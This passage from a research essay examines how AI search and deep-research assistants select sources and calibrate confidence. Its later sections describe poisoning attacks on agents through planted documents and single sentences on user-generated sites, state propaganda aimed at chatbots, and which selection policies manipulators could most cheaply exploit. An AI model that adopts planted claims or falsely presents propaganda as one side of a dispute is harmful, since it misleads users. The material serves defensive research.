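Koriat and colleagues' participants thought of the reasons themselves, whereas an assistant would read somebody else's. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, came closer to testing the effect of reading. They prompted people to consider the opposite view, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made that view more noticeable. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. If language models respond similarly, an assistant would gain more from reading a good case against its answer than from an instruction to be objective. But the experiments measured bias in how people judged new evidence and in how they tested their impressions of others, and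 did not measure calibration.

Later studies had mixed results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number people have just seen influences their estimates. Experts in a real-world setting were less influenced by the number after they listed arguments against it. But when lawyers listed reasons they might not achieve their goals in a case, their predictions were no better calibrated.

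Considering the opposite could also worsen calibration on easy questions by giving people more reasons for doubt when they are already underconfident. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a task in which people were right 53% of the time but 68% confident on average. If they had stated 68% every time, their expected Brier score would be about 0.27, which is worse than always saying 50%. But overconfidence shrinks as people get more answers right, and above about 80% accuracy they often become underconfident.

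Outside the laboratory, Philip Tetlock collected forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts who drew on several theories, whom he called foxes, were better calibrated than hedgehogs, who explained most events with one big idea. Tetlock measured these styles of thinking instead of assigning them, so the foxes may have differed in other ways too. He also found that considering alternatives did not always help. When experts worked through detailed scenarios, many foxes gave too much probability to too many of them, and their totals exceeded 100%. Analysts trained in Heuer's method made the same mistake.

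### DeepTRACE and the measurement of overconfidence

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public AI search engines and deep research agents using 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on both sides of public controversies. A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as agreeing with, disagreeing with or neutral toward the view implied by the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

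The model also rated how confident each answer's wording was, from 1 to 5. Its ratings correlated fairly well with human annotators' ratings (0.72 on 100 answers). An answer counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and had a confidence rating of 5.

| Deep research agent, August 2025 | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com | 63.1% | 19.6% |
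| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Perplexity's ordinary search mode gave one-sided answers to more than 83% of the questions, and over 90% of its answers sounded very confident. Its deep research mode was usually one-sided too but seldom sounded certain. Copilot's agent was almost always one-sided, but none of its one-sided answers received the top confidence rating. An agent can therefore word its answers cautiously without covering the other side.

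The questions were leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which probably raised the rate of one-sided answers. An answer may reasonably give only reasons against a proposal if that is what the user asked for. It is more worrying that GPT-5 Deep Research argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and against a ban when asked why we should not.

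An assistant that sides with whatever view a question assumes would be poorly calibrated on factual questions. Suppose one user asks why aspartame causes cancer, another asks why it doesn't, and the assistant tells each that the view in their question is 90% likely to be true. Whichever view is right, one answer gets a Brier score of 0.01 and the other gets 0.81, for an average of 0.41. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.

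DeepTRACE can't show whether two-sided answers are better calibrated, because Narayanan Venkit and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. An answer with twenty statements for a view and one against it counts as two-sided, and so does one that gives equal space to a discredited theory. An answer with only neutral statements counts as one-sided.

Confident wording is also an unreliable guide to a model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked 13 models the same questions repeatedly and measured their internal confidence by how consistent the answers were. They then calculated each model's average confidence when it used a given phrase, such as "it is likely". For GPT-5, these averages were off by 11 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and by 26 points on questions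 from other datasets. "It is likely" can therefore reflect different levels of confidence in answers about medicine and history.

Asking an assistant to state its confidence as a percentage may not improve calibration. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four measures of confidence on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal probabilities for each option were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model repeated its answer, how confident its wording was, and, worst of all, the percentage it stated. An assistant without access to internal probabilities could answer a question several times and report how often it reached the same conclusion. But if it used the same slanted sources each time, it could be consistently wrong.

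Wording still matters because users respond to it. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* that about 15% of GPT-4o's most strongly worded answers were wrong, and that people relied too much on such wording in all five languages tested. People rely less on an answer when the model hedges, so a badly calibrated hedge can lead them to ignore a correct answer.

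*ConflictScore* (2026) proposes a newer measure of overconfident claims on points where the source documents conflict. It counts a conflict when at least one document supports a claim and at least one contradicts it. This is closer to what an assistant needs than a test of tone, because it compares the answer with the evidence. But under that definition, one page claiming the Earth is flat would create a conflict with any number of documents that say it is round.

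### What retrieved documents do to a model's confidence

A well-calibrated assistant should become less confident when it finds good evidence against its answer, but models do this only partly. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested six small, openly available models on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. The researchers varied which pages the models saw and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no".

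| Pages provided | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.157 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.068 |
| Wrong page only | 42.5% | 0.474 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.134 |
| Both, wrong page first | 71.4% | 0.230 |

These averages allow a rough comparison between policies. An assistant that read one page at random would get the correct page half the time, so its expected Brier score would be 0.271. If it read both pages in random order, its score would be 0.182, so reading an advocate from each side is much better than reading one at random. Reading a single page would be better than reading both only if the assistant could pick the correct page more than about 72% of the time.

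The models would have scored 0.157 without reading anything, better than they did after reading both pages. They already knew most of the answers, and the wrong pages hurt their scores more than the correct pages helped. An assistant couldn't rely on prior knowledge this way for a question about new research. But on familiar questions, adding for balance a weak source that argues for the other side could make its answers worse.

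The models also didn't lose enough confidence when the evidence conflicted. Adding the wrong page after the correct one lowered average confidence by 4.8 percentage points, but lowered accuracy by 9.1. Putting the wrong page first lowered confidence by 6.0 points and accuracy by 20.2. When the models saw only the wrong page, their confidence didn't help in deciding which answers to withhold, since keeping only the most confident quarter reduced accuracy by 2.1 points.

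Han and colleagues didn't test comparative sources, since none of the pages was selected because it weighed both answers. The models were also much smaller than those in leading research agents, and they had to choose "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

Models that reason before answering can have the same problem. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked models to reason step by step, answer, and state their confidence. In one experiment, they gave two models a passage with the right answer, then added two passages supporting a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, but their calibration became much worse. When they added two unhelpful passages instead, the models' confidence rose.

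*NOVA* and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) partly disagree about the effect of unhelpful documents. The earlier paper found that models were very well calibrated if at least one document was helpful, and that adding many unhelpful documents made no significant difference. Calibration was worse when no document was helpful. If that result holds for contested questions, finding the best evidence for the right answer matters more than the proportions of the sources. An assistant doesn't know in advance which answer is right, so it has a reason to search for good evidence on each side.

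*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) offers an explanation for how searching can make an agent overconfident. When an agent runs faulty code, it often gets an error message, but a web search usually returns results even if they are irrelevant or wrong, so the agent gets little sign of failure. It may then treat the search itself as proof that it has checked its answer. By this account, an assistant that found three pages supporting its view and never looked for opposing ones would get no sign that its search was incomplete.

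Researchers have proposed several ways to correct this:

- Liu and colleagues trained models on about 2,000 examples to judge whether each passage was useful before answering. If the passages contradicted one another, the model was supposed to rely on what it already knew. This improved calibration, and it is a sensible rule for familiar facts. On a contested question, though, the model's existing opinion may be no more reliable than the documents.
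- *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) found that models tend to repeat whatever document they have just read. On questions they could answer correctly without help, a Qwen model was right only 8.2% of the time after reading a wrong document, and a Llama model only 12.0%. The proposed system writes down what the model knows before it answers, reports that separately from what the document says, and lets the user state how far to trust the documents.
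- Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models so that their confidence before answering matched how often they succeeded with each set of evidence. The models' confidence then responded to which evidence was present, as well as to how much there was.

These methods improve how a model judges the documents it has, but they don't show whether those documents are representative. Xiao and colleagues developed a partial correction that uses the agent's search records. If an agent had an 80% chance of reading one document and a 20% chance of reading another, the second should count four times as much as the first in an estimate of what the whole collection supports. When an agent had no chance of reading some documents, the method gives a range instead of a single estimate. This could show that an assistant's evidence is too incomplete to justify much confidence,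 but the method requires a defined collection of documents, which the open web doesn't provide.

### Direct comparisons of selection policies

No published experiment appears to have tested how comparative preference, paired-advocate retrieval, method-based inclusion and the other policies differ in their effect on calibration. The closest comparison is *Factual Yet One-Sided*, which tested four ways of choosing five documents for an answer. It used 210 questions on controversial issues and a collection to which the researchers had added accurate but one-sided documents. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the answers, and another model scored each +1 if it supported the proposal in the question, −1 if it opposed the proposal and 0 if it was neutral.

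| How the system chose five documents | Average score when the added documents were in favour | Average score when they were against |
|---|---|---|
| The five highest-ranked | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five that were relevant but different from one another | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two in favour, two against and one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |

The fixed quota in the last row resembles paired-advocate retrieval. It kept the average closest to zero, but its advantage over choosing varied documents was statistically clear only when the added documents were against the proposal. Variety isn't a good substitute for balance because five documents can make five different arguments for the same conclusion.

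When no documents had been added to the collection, combining the quota with an instruction to weigh both sides raised the answers' rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, while their rating for verifiable accuracy stayed at about 4.8.

An average of zero doesn't mean the answers were well calibrated, because a system could argue strongly in favour on half the questions and strongly against on the rest. The quota also hides how the evidence is divided. If 18 documents support an answer and two oppose it, the model receives two of each, just as it would if the numbers were reversed. The researchers chose questions without a single accepted answer, so this was less of a problem for them than it would be for a question about vaccine safety.

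Forecasting questions would allow a direct test, because events eventually show which answers were right. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) compared a structured forecasting system with three deep research agents on 142 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The structured system had the best Brier score and used far fewer searches. It ran on GPT-5.4, as did one of the agents, while the other two ran on older OpenAI models. The result shows that more searching doesn't necessarily produce better probabilities, but it isn't evidence for any selection policy, because the systems differed in much more than how they chose sources.

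To test selection policies, researchers could keep the model, the questions and the number of documents the same and change only the selection rule. They would need questions where the evidence strongly favors one answer as well as close ones, since a policy that lowered the assistant's confidence to 60% on every answer might look good on the close questions alone. If the assistant gave the same answers under two policies and got 70% of them right, but stated 90% confidence under one policy and 70% under the other, about 165 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Real policies would probably differ by less, so testing them would take more questions.

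Forecasts can't represent every kind of contested question. Many scientific disputes have no clear resolution date, and few forecasting questions have systematic reviews. Researchers could add medical questions that large trials later settled, and let the assistant read only documents from before those trials. They would have to check that the model hadn't learned the results in training.

### False balance and due weight

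The main objection to seeking out sources that weigh rival hypotheses is that they can make a strong case look weak. Climate change is the standard example. Nearly all climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but for many years journalists often quoted one scientist who accepted this and one person who denied it. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017), Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker found that people who read such coverage underestimated how much scientists agreed. The effect was larger among supporters of free markets.

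In the same research, explaining the misleading technique beforehand or stating the scientific consensus counteracted the effects of misinformation. But a consensus figure might not be enough if the rest of an answer gives the two sides equal prominence. Koehler (2016), in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*, showed people how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues. Those who also read comments from one expert on each side found it harder to distinguish issues on which the experts agreed from those on which they were divided, even though they had the exact numbers. An assistant that writes "97% of experts agree" and then gives each side one paragraph could have the same effect on its users.

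These experiments tested human readers. Language models might make the same mistake, since Han and colleagues' models gave too much weight to a single wrong page. But nobody seems to have repeated Koehler's experiment with models. The danger is greatest if an assistant prefers comparative sources on settled questions, where mainstream experts may no longer discuss the rival hypothesis.

Wikipedia's rule of due weight is one reply to this objection. Editors must represent significant views "in proportion to the prominence of each viewpoint" in reliable sources. A view's popularity among the public or editors doesn't count. An article about the Earth therefore doesn't need to discuss the belief that the Earth is flat. An article about that belief can describe it in detail, but must make clear that scientists reject it.

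An assistant could apply due weight when it writes but not when it chooses what to read. Suppose that 18 of the top 20 documents support one answer and two support another. If the assistant picked five at random, it would have about a 55% chance of missing the minority view completely. It would do better to read a good source for each view and then give each view the space that the evidence warrants. A strict quota of sources is a reasonable way to search, but it would be a poor basis for dividing up the answer.

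Due weight has problems of its own. Editors have to decide which sources are reliable before they can measure prominence, and people on opposite sides of a dispute often disagree about which sources those are. Citation bias and research that a company funds to create doubt can both make a view more prominent than the evidence justifies. A new finding may have received less weight than it deserves because other researchers haven't had time to respond to it.

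An answer that 80% of experts support may be more or less than 80% likely to be true, depending partly on how independently they reached their views. If records exist, the assistant could check how often the majority view turned out to be right in similar disputes.

*Super Research* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI reports, scoring whether a report's certainty and distribution of evidence match the real ambiguity of the question, as recorded in a reference map of the research. A report should lose marks for presenting an open question as settled, and could also lose them for the reverse. DeepTRACE's measures penalise only the first error. The score depends on whether the people who build the reference map have judged the evidence correctly, a difficulty that Wikipedia's editors also face.

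## How source selection affects exposure to manipulation

Companies, governments and campaigners already write web pages to influence AI systems. If assistants preferred sources that weigh rival hypotheses, some of them would write pages that appear to do so. Any source-selection policy creates a similar incentive, because people who learn the rule can write to suit it. A policy that works well on today's web could therefore work less well once assistants adopt it.

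### Why answering objections persuades people

A writer who doesn't care about the truth may still have a reason to discuss the other side. *Meta‐analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one‐sided and two‐sided messages* (Allen, 1991) pooled experiments and found that two-sided messages persuaded people more than one-sided messages when they raised objections and answered them (refutational messages), but less when they left the objections unanswered (nonrefutational messages).

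O'Keefe (1999) found the same pattern in a larger meta-analysis, at least for topics other than advertising. On those topics, refutational messages also seemed more credible. The audience's education and initial opinion made little difference. The table uses the effect sizes from O'Keefe (2002), *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. The last column shows what each correlation would mean if half of all readers ended up agreeing with the message they read.

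| Message compared with a one-sided one | Studies | Average correlation with persuasion | Readers who agree (two-sided message, then one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises objections and answers them | 42 | 0.08 | 54%, 46% |
| Raises objections without answering them | 65 | −0.05 | 47.5%, 52.5% |

These effects are small and vary a lot from one experiment to the next. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) found an average correlation of −0.002 across all 107 comparisons, because the effects of the two kinds of message roughly cancelled out. They estimated that the correlation in a new experiment could fall between −0.28 and 0.27. Giving people more evidence had a larger and more consistent effect, with an average correlation of 0.23 and a range of 0.04 to 0.40. A manipulator might therefore gain more by adding evidence, real or invented, than by answering objections.

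The experiments measured persuasion, not truth, so an author could get the same small advantage by answering objections to a false conclusion. Close reading offers some protection, because in the research O'Keefe reviewed, people who thought harder about a message were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. An assistant that checked only whether a page answered objections, not how well, would lose this protection.

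Honest authors may also be at a disadvantage because they admit when an objection has no good answer yet, which readers may find unpersuasive. A manipulator can avoid this by raising only objections that are easy to answer. An assistant therefore shouldn't prefer a source just because it answers every objection it mentions.

### When advocates imitate comparative authors

The likelihood-ratio model shows how much imitation could weaken the evidence from sources that appear comparative. As before, a comparative author's assertion of a hypothesis H has a likelihood ratio of 4 (0.8/0.2), and an advocate's has a ratio of 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Suppose that advocates wrote half of the sources that appear comparative. Such a source then asserts H with probability 0.85 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false, so the ratio falls to about 2.1. A reader who initially gave H a 50% probability should then raise it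 to 68% instead of 80%.

Ordinary advocates sometimes decline to assert a hypothesis H when it is false, but a manipulator hired to promote H would assert it every time. The table compares the two cases.

| Share of apparently comparative sources in disguise | Ratio with ordinary advocates | Belief in H, starting from 50% | Ratio with hired manipulators | Belief in H, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
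| None | 4.0 | 80% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10% | 3.4 | 77% | 2.9 | 75% |
| 25% | 2.8 | 73% | 2.1 | 68% |
| 50% | 2.1 | 68% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 100% | 1.5 | 60% | 1.0 | 50% |

Hired manipulators who write a quarter of the sources do as much damage as ordinary advocates who write half of them. If manipulators write more than half of the sources that appear to weigh rival hypotheses, a verdict from one of those sources is weaker evidence than a verdict from an open advocate.

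An assistant that didn't know about the disguise would keep using a ratio of 4. If ordinary advocates were behind half the sources, it would state 80% confidence in conclusions that were right 68% of the time. If text extraction also reversed one verdict in five, the true ratio would fall to about 1.6.

The share of disguised sources would also depend on the policy. If a topic had 100 genuine comparisons and 10 imitations, imitations would make up 9% of the total. A campaign that used a language model to write 90 more imitations would raise that share to 50%. All these numbers are illustrative, and they apply only to verdicts. An imitation that cites a real trial can still lead an assistant to useful data.

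### Experiments with misleading documents

Deep research agents often accept a false conclusion after finding a single document that supports it. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and write documents supporting it. The researchers presented the documents as papers, blogs, news articles or social media posts from institutions of high, medium or low authority. They added the documents to the collections that agents searched, without publishing anything on the web.

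They then tested two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. No report endorsed the false conclusion without the documents, but 54.7% did with one document. The researchers didn't count reports that only mentioned the conclusion. Adding more documents never raised the rate above 61%.

| What the researchers varied | Version | Open-source agents that adopted the false conclusion | Gemini Deep Research |
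|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| | News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| | Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| Authority of the institution | High | 61.0% | 54% |
| | Medium | 57.7% | 46% |
| | Low | 46.2% | 8% |
| When the agent received it | Before research began | 40.5% | Not tested |
| | During research | 44.2% | Not tested |
| | Just before writing | 85.5% | Not tested |

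Timing had the largest effect on the open-source agents. An agent that receives a false document early may later find evidence against it, but one that receives it just before writing can't. If a last-minute source changes an assistant's conclusion, the assistant should therefore run another search before relying on that source.

The language models running the agents could recognise the documents as misleading when asked to check them, but often accepted them while working on a longer report. Before the experiment, five models with search tools, including the three that later ran the agents, checked every document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as misleading.

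Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. They instructed the agent to verify important claims, and they had a second agent check the finished report.

| Defence | Range of adoption rates across the three models |
|---|---|
| None | 60% to 76% |
| Instruction to verify claims | 37% to 57% |
| Second agent checks the report | 20% to 58% |
| Both | 15% to 62% |

For one model, using both defences worked slightly worse than using either alone, probably because the second agent searched the same collection, which still contained the misleading documents. Checking claims against a separate collection, such as a trial register, might work better, but the experiment didn't test this.

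The experiment also didn't vary whether a document discussed a rival hypothesis, so it can't show whether a fake comparison misleads agents more than a plain assertion does. Some of the false conclusions concerned invented methods or results, which nobody would have had a reason to rebut. On a well-known contested question, an agent is more likely to find a rebuttal. Still, the agents were more easily misled by documents that looked like papers, and formatting a document as a careful comparison could have a similar effect.

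A manipulator may need only one sentence. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated adding a sentence to a page on a site where anyone can post, such as Reddit. The sentence recommended an invented product or service. Three open-source agents received the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and when they did, 38% to 51% of their reports mentioned the product or service.

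The agents' susceptibility depended on the topic. Agents that received the page mentioned an invented roadside assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but mentioned an invented cryptocurrency investment in at most 30%. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of all reports mentioned a compound that didn't exist.

Each agent ran several searches, but the same few pages kept appearing in the results for related questions. Running more searches therefore doesn't guarantee independent sources. Commercial systems may differ in their exposure, since 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations were to sites with user-generated content, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the attack on either system without putting false material on the live web.

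The researchers found no defence without a drawback. Blocking eight sites with user-generated content stopped the attack but reduced the average number of sources from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' quality score barely changed, although the researchers doubted that it would reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. Software that looks for unnatural text failed because the added sentences were more fluent than ordinary posts. Comparing whole reports also failed, because the rest of each report looked normal.

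An assistant that prefers sources that weigh rival hypotheses would probably give little weight to a recommendation that doesn't discuss alternatives. But it might favour a forum thread in which many people disagree, and a comment planted in that thread would then gain credibility from a discussion its author had no part in. The assistant should treat each comment as a separate source.

### Manufactured doubt

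The tobacco industry imitated open-minded inquiry long before the web. In January 1954, US cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that lung cancer had many possible causes, that authorities disagreed about which was responsible, and that the statistics linking it to smoking could apply equally to other aspects of modern life. They also promised to fund research. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product" in an internal memo in 1969.

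The Frank Statement has several features that an assistant might look for in a comparative source. It mentions rival hypotheses, avoids a firm verdict and calls for more evidence. But it doesn't estimate how well any of the rivals could explain the data.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made such an estimate in 1959. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might cause people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield and colleagues showed that a hidden trait could fully account for this only if it was at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found such a trait. They concluded firmly that smoking causes lung cancer, but they had weighed the rival hypothesis far more carefully than the tobacco companies had.

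A company that always calls the evidence inconclusive would do so whether or not its product was harmful, so its statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it isn't evidence either way. An assistant that took the statement as a fair summary would be less confident than the evidence warrants, whereas most propaganda is meant to make people too confident.

Paying for research can create doubt too. A tobacco company could fund accurate studies of air pollution and lung cancer that wouldn't show whether smoking was safe. A review protocol that fixes the question in advance would exclude those studies. An assistant would be easier to mislead if it judged a view by the number of papers or reviews supporting it, since authors with industry ties can produce both.

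Scientists with no conflict of interest sometimes reject a consensus for good reasons, so it would be a mistake to treat all doubt as manufactured. A better test is to ask what evidence would settle the matter. A sincere doubter can usually name a study that would settle it, while a company that profits from doubt has a reason to keep asking for more studies.

### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

Researchers disagree about how often propaganda influences chatbots. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes Pravda, a network of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites appear independent but republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's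 claims about a third of the time.

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, eight times each, and found that 5% of the 416 answers supported disinformation and 8% cited Pravda sites. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation.

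They also offered a different explanation for the failures. Chatbots cited Pravda almost entirely in answers about obscure claims that reputable outlets hadn't covered, a gap known as a data void. If only propagandists have written about a claim, a search will find only propaganda, even if nobody designed it to mislead AI.

Studies from 2026 are just as divided:

- According to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts. It appears to have counted the sources that chatbots cited, not whether they endorsed a false claim.
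- The British think tank Demos tested five models on material from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian influence operation that poses as a human rights organisation. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that about one in six of the 3,000 answers supported its claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% rebutted them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a critical blog post, objects that Demos asked leading questions and didn't show that Russia had deliberately designed the websites to fool AI.
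- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Both repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers, though often with a warning.
- Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, ran by far the largest test, with 6,000 questions and nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Less than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.
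- NewsGuard also worked with NPR on a test of 30 false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concludes that the chatbots did "surprisingly well".

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers asked and what they counted. GDI's figure of 70% includes answers that repeated a claim in order to challenge it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. For Mistral, the figures were 48% and about 34%. These rates are still well above Greene and Shapiro's, as one would expect from questions chosen for their lack of reliable coverage. Propaganda seems to have little influence on answers to most questions about the war in Ukraine, but much more when few reliable sources have addressed the question.

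Preferring comparative sources would help little in a data void, where reliable sources are scarce and there may be no genuine comparison to find. Seeking balance could even make matters worse. In Alyukov and colleagues' study, about ten of the chatbot answers that cited Pravda sites presented those sites as one side of "conflicting reports". This false balance treats a propaganda site as a credible party to a dispute.

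Blocking known propaganda sites is only a partial solution. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one, but about as many answers agreed with the sites' claims as before. The test was too small to detect a modest change, and other sites may have carried the same claims.

One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Mistral's eight answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to presenting the capture as fact. Claude repeated the claim, but explained that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. That explanation would help a reader more than a count of the sites that had reported the capture.

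### What each policy rewards

| Policy | What a manipulator gains by producing | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by relevance | Pages on questions that few others have answered | Chatbots often repeated claims from data voids |
| Ranking by authority | Pages that seem to come from respected institutions | High-authority documents misled agents more often than low-authority ones |
| Comparative preference | One-sided arguments in the form of a comparison | No direct test |
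| Paired-advocate retrieval | An advocate for a view with almost no support | Chatbots presented propaganda as one side of "conflicting reports" |
| Method-based inclusion | Invented studies, or real ones selected for their results | Documents that looked like papers misled agents most often |

Comparative preference is probably the easiest of these policies to exploit on a question with plenty of reliable coverage. A writer can satisfy it with text alone, and language models write that kind of text well. To exploit strict method-based inclusion, a manipulator would need a study that could pass checks of its registration, data and authors. A loose version would be much easier to exploit, because anyone can describe a randomised trial that never took place.

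With paired-advocate retrieval, a manipulator gains nothing by pretending to be neutral, because the assistant already expects both sources to be biased. But the policy has a different weakness. It guarantees each side a place, so a manipulator can claim one by inventing a dispute. Checking that a rival hypothesis is credible before pairing advocates would reduce this risk.

### What each signal costs to fake

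A signal of reliability is useful only if honest authors are more likely to send it than manipulators. Suppose again that ordinary advocates in disguise wrote half of the apparently comparative sources. If 90% of genuine comparative authors and 80% of disguised advocates include a section on limitations, selecting sources with such a section lowers the advocates' share only from 50% to 47%. A signal that 60% of genuine authors and 10% of disguised advocates could provide would lower it to 14% and raise the likelihood ratio of a verdict from 2.1 to about 3.2.

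Rejecting every source without the second signal would also discard 40% of the genuine comparisons. It is better to give extra weight to sources that have the signal than to exclude all the others. Four signals are harder to fake than a balanced discussion:

| Signal | Cheap imitation | What a convincing fake would need | How an assistant can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent corroboration | The same claim on many websites | Separate groups with separate evidence | Trace each report to its origin |
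| Complete citation | A long reference list | References to the studies that contradict the conclusion | Compare the list with a systematic review or a database search |
| Preregistration | A statement that the authors registered their plan | A public entry dated before data collection | Open the entry and compare it with the paper |
| Opponents' signatures | Quotations from critics | A known critic who agrees to be a co-author | Check the critic's earlier work and own list of publications |

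Independent corroboration is easy to fake if an assistant counts websites. Counting five copies of one advocate's claim separately would raise the assistant's confidence in it from 50% to 88%, whereas counting them as one source would raise it to 60%. Genuine corroboration is much harder to produce because a second group has to collect its own evidence.

Complete citation is unusual among the signs of a careful source because even a manipulator who imitates it successfully helps the reader. Citing every relevant study gives the assistant the means to discover that the conclusion is wrong. The assistant still has to read those studies. It also needs another list to check that the citations are complete, and one may not exist for a new or obscure question.

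Preregistration mainly protects against selective reporting. Suppose a company runs 20 trials of a useless product, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one trial will be positive is 64%, and the company could publish only that one. If it had registered all 20, an assistant could find the other 19 in the register. But registering a plan takes little effort, and registration doesn't prove that the researchers collected the data honestly or registered the plan before looking at them.

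A manipulator would probably find opponents' signatures on a joint paper the hardest signal to obtain. A manipulator can invent a critic, but not one with a long record of publishing the opposite view. Hiring a real critic is possible but expensive, and the critic's reputation would suffer if anyone found out. Opponents rarely write papers together, so this signal will seldom be available.

Sometimes no source will have any of these signals. The assistant should then say where the claim came from and that it found no independent confirmation, as Claude did for Volnoye, instead of choosing the page that seems most balanced.
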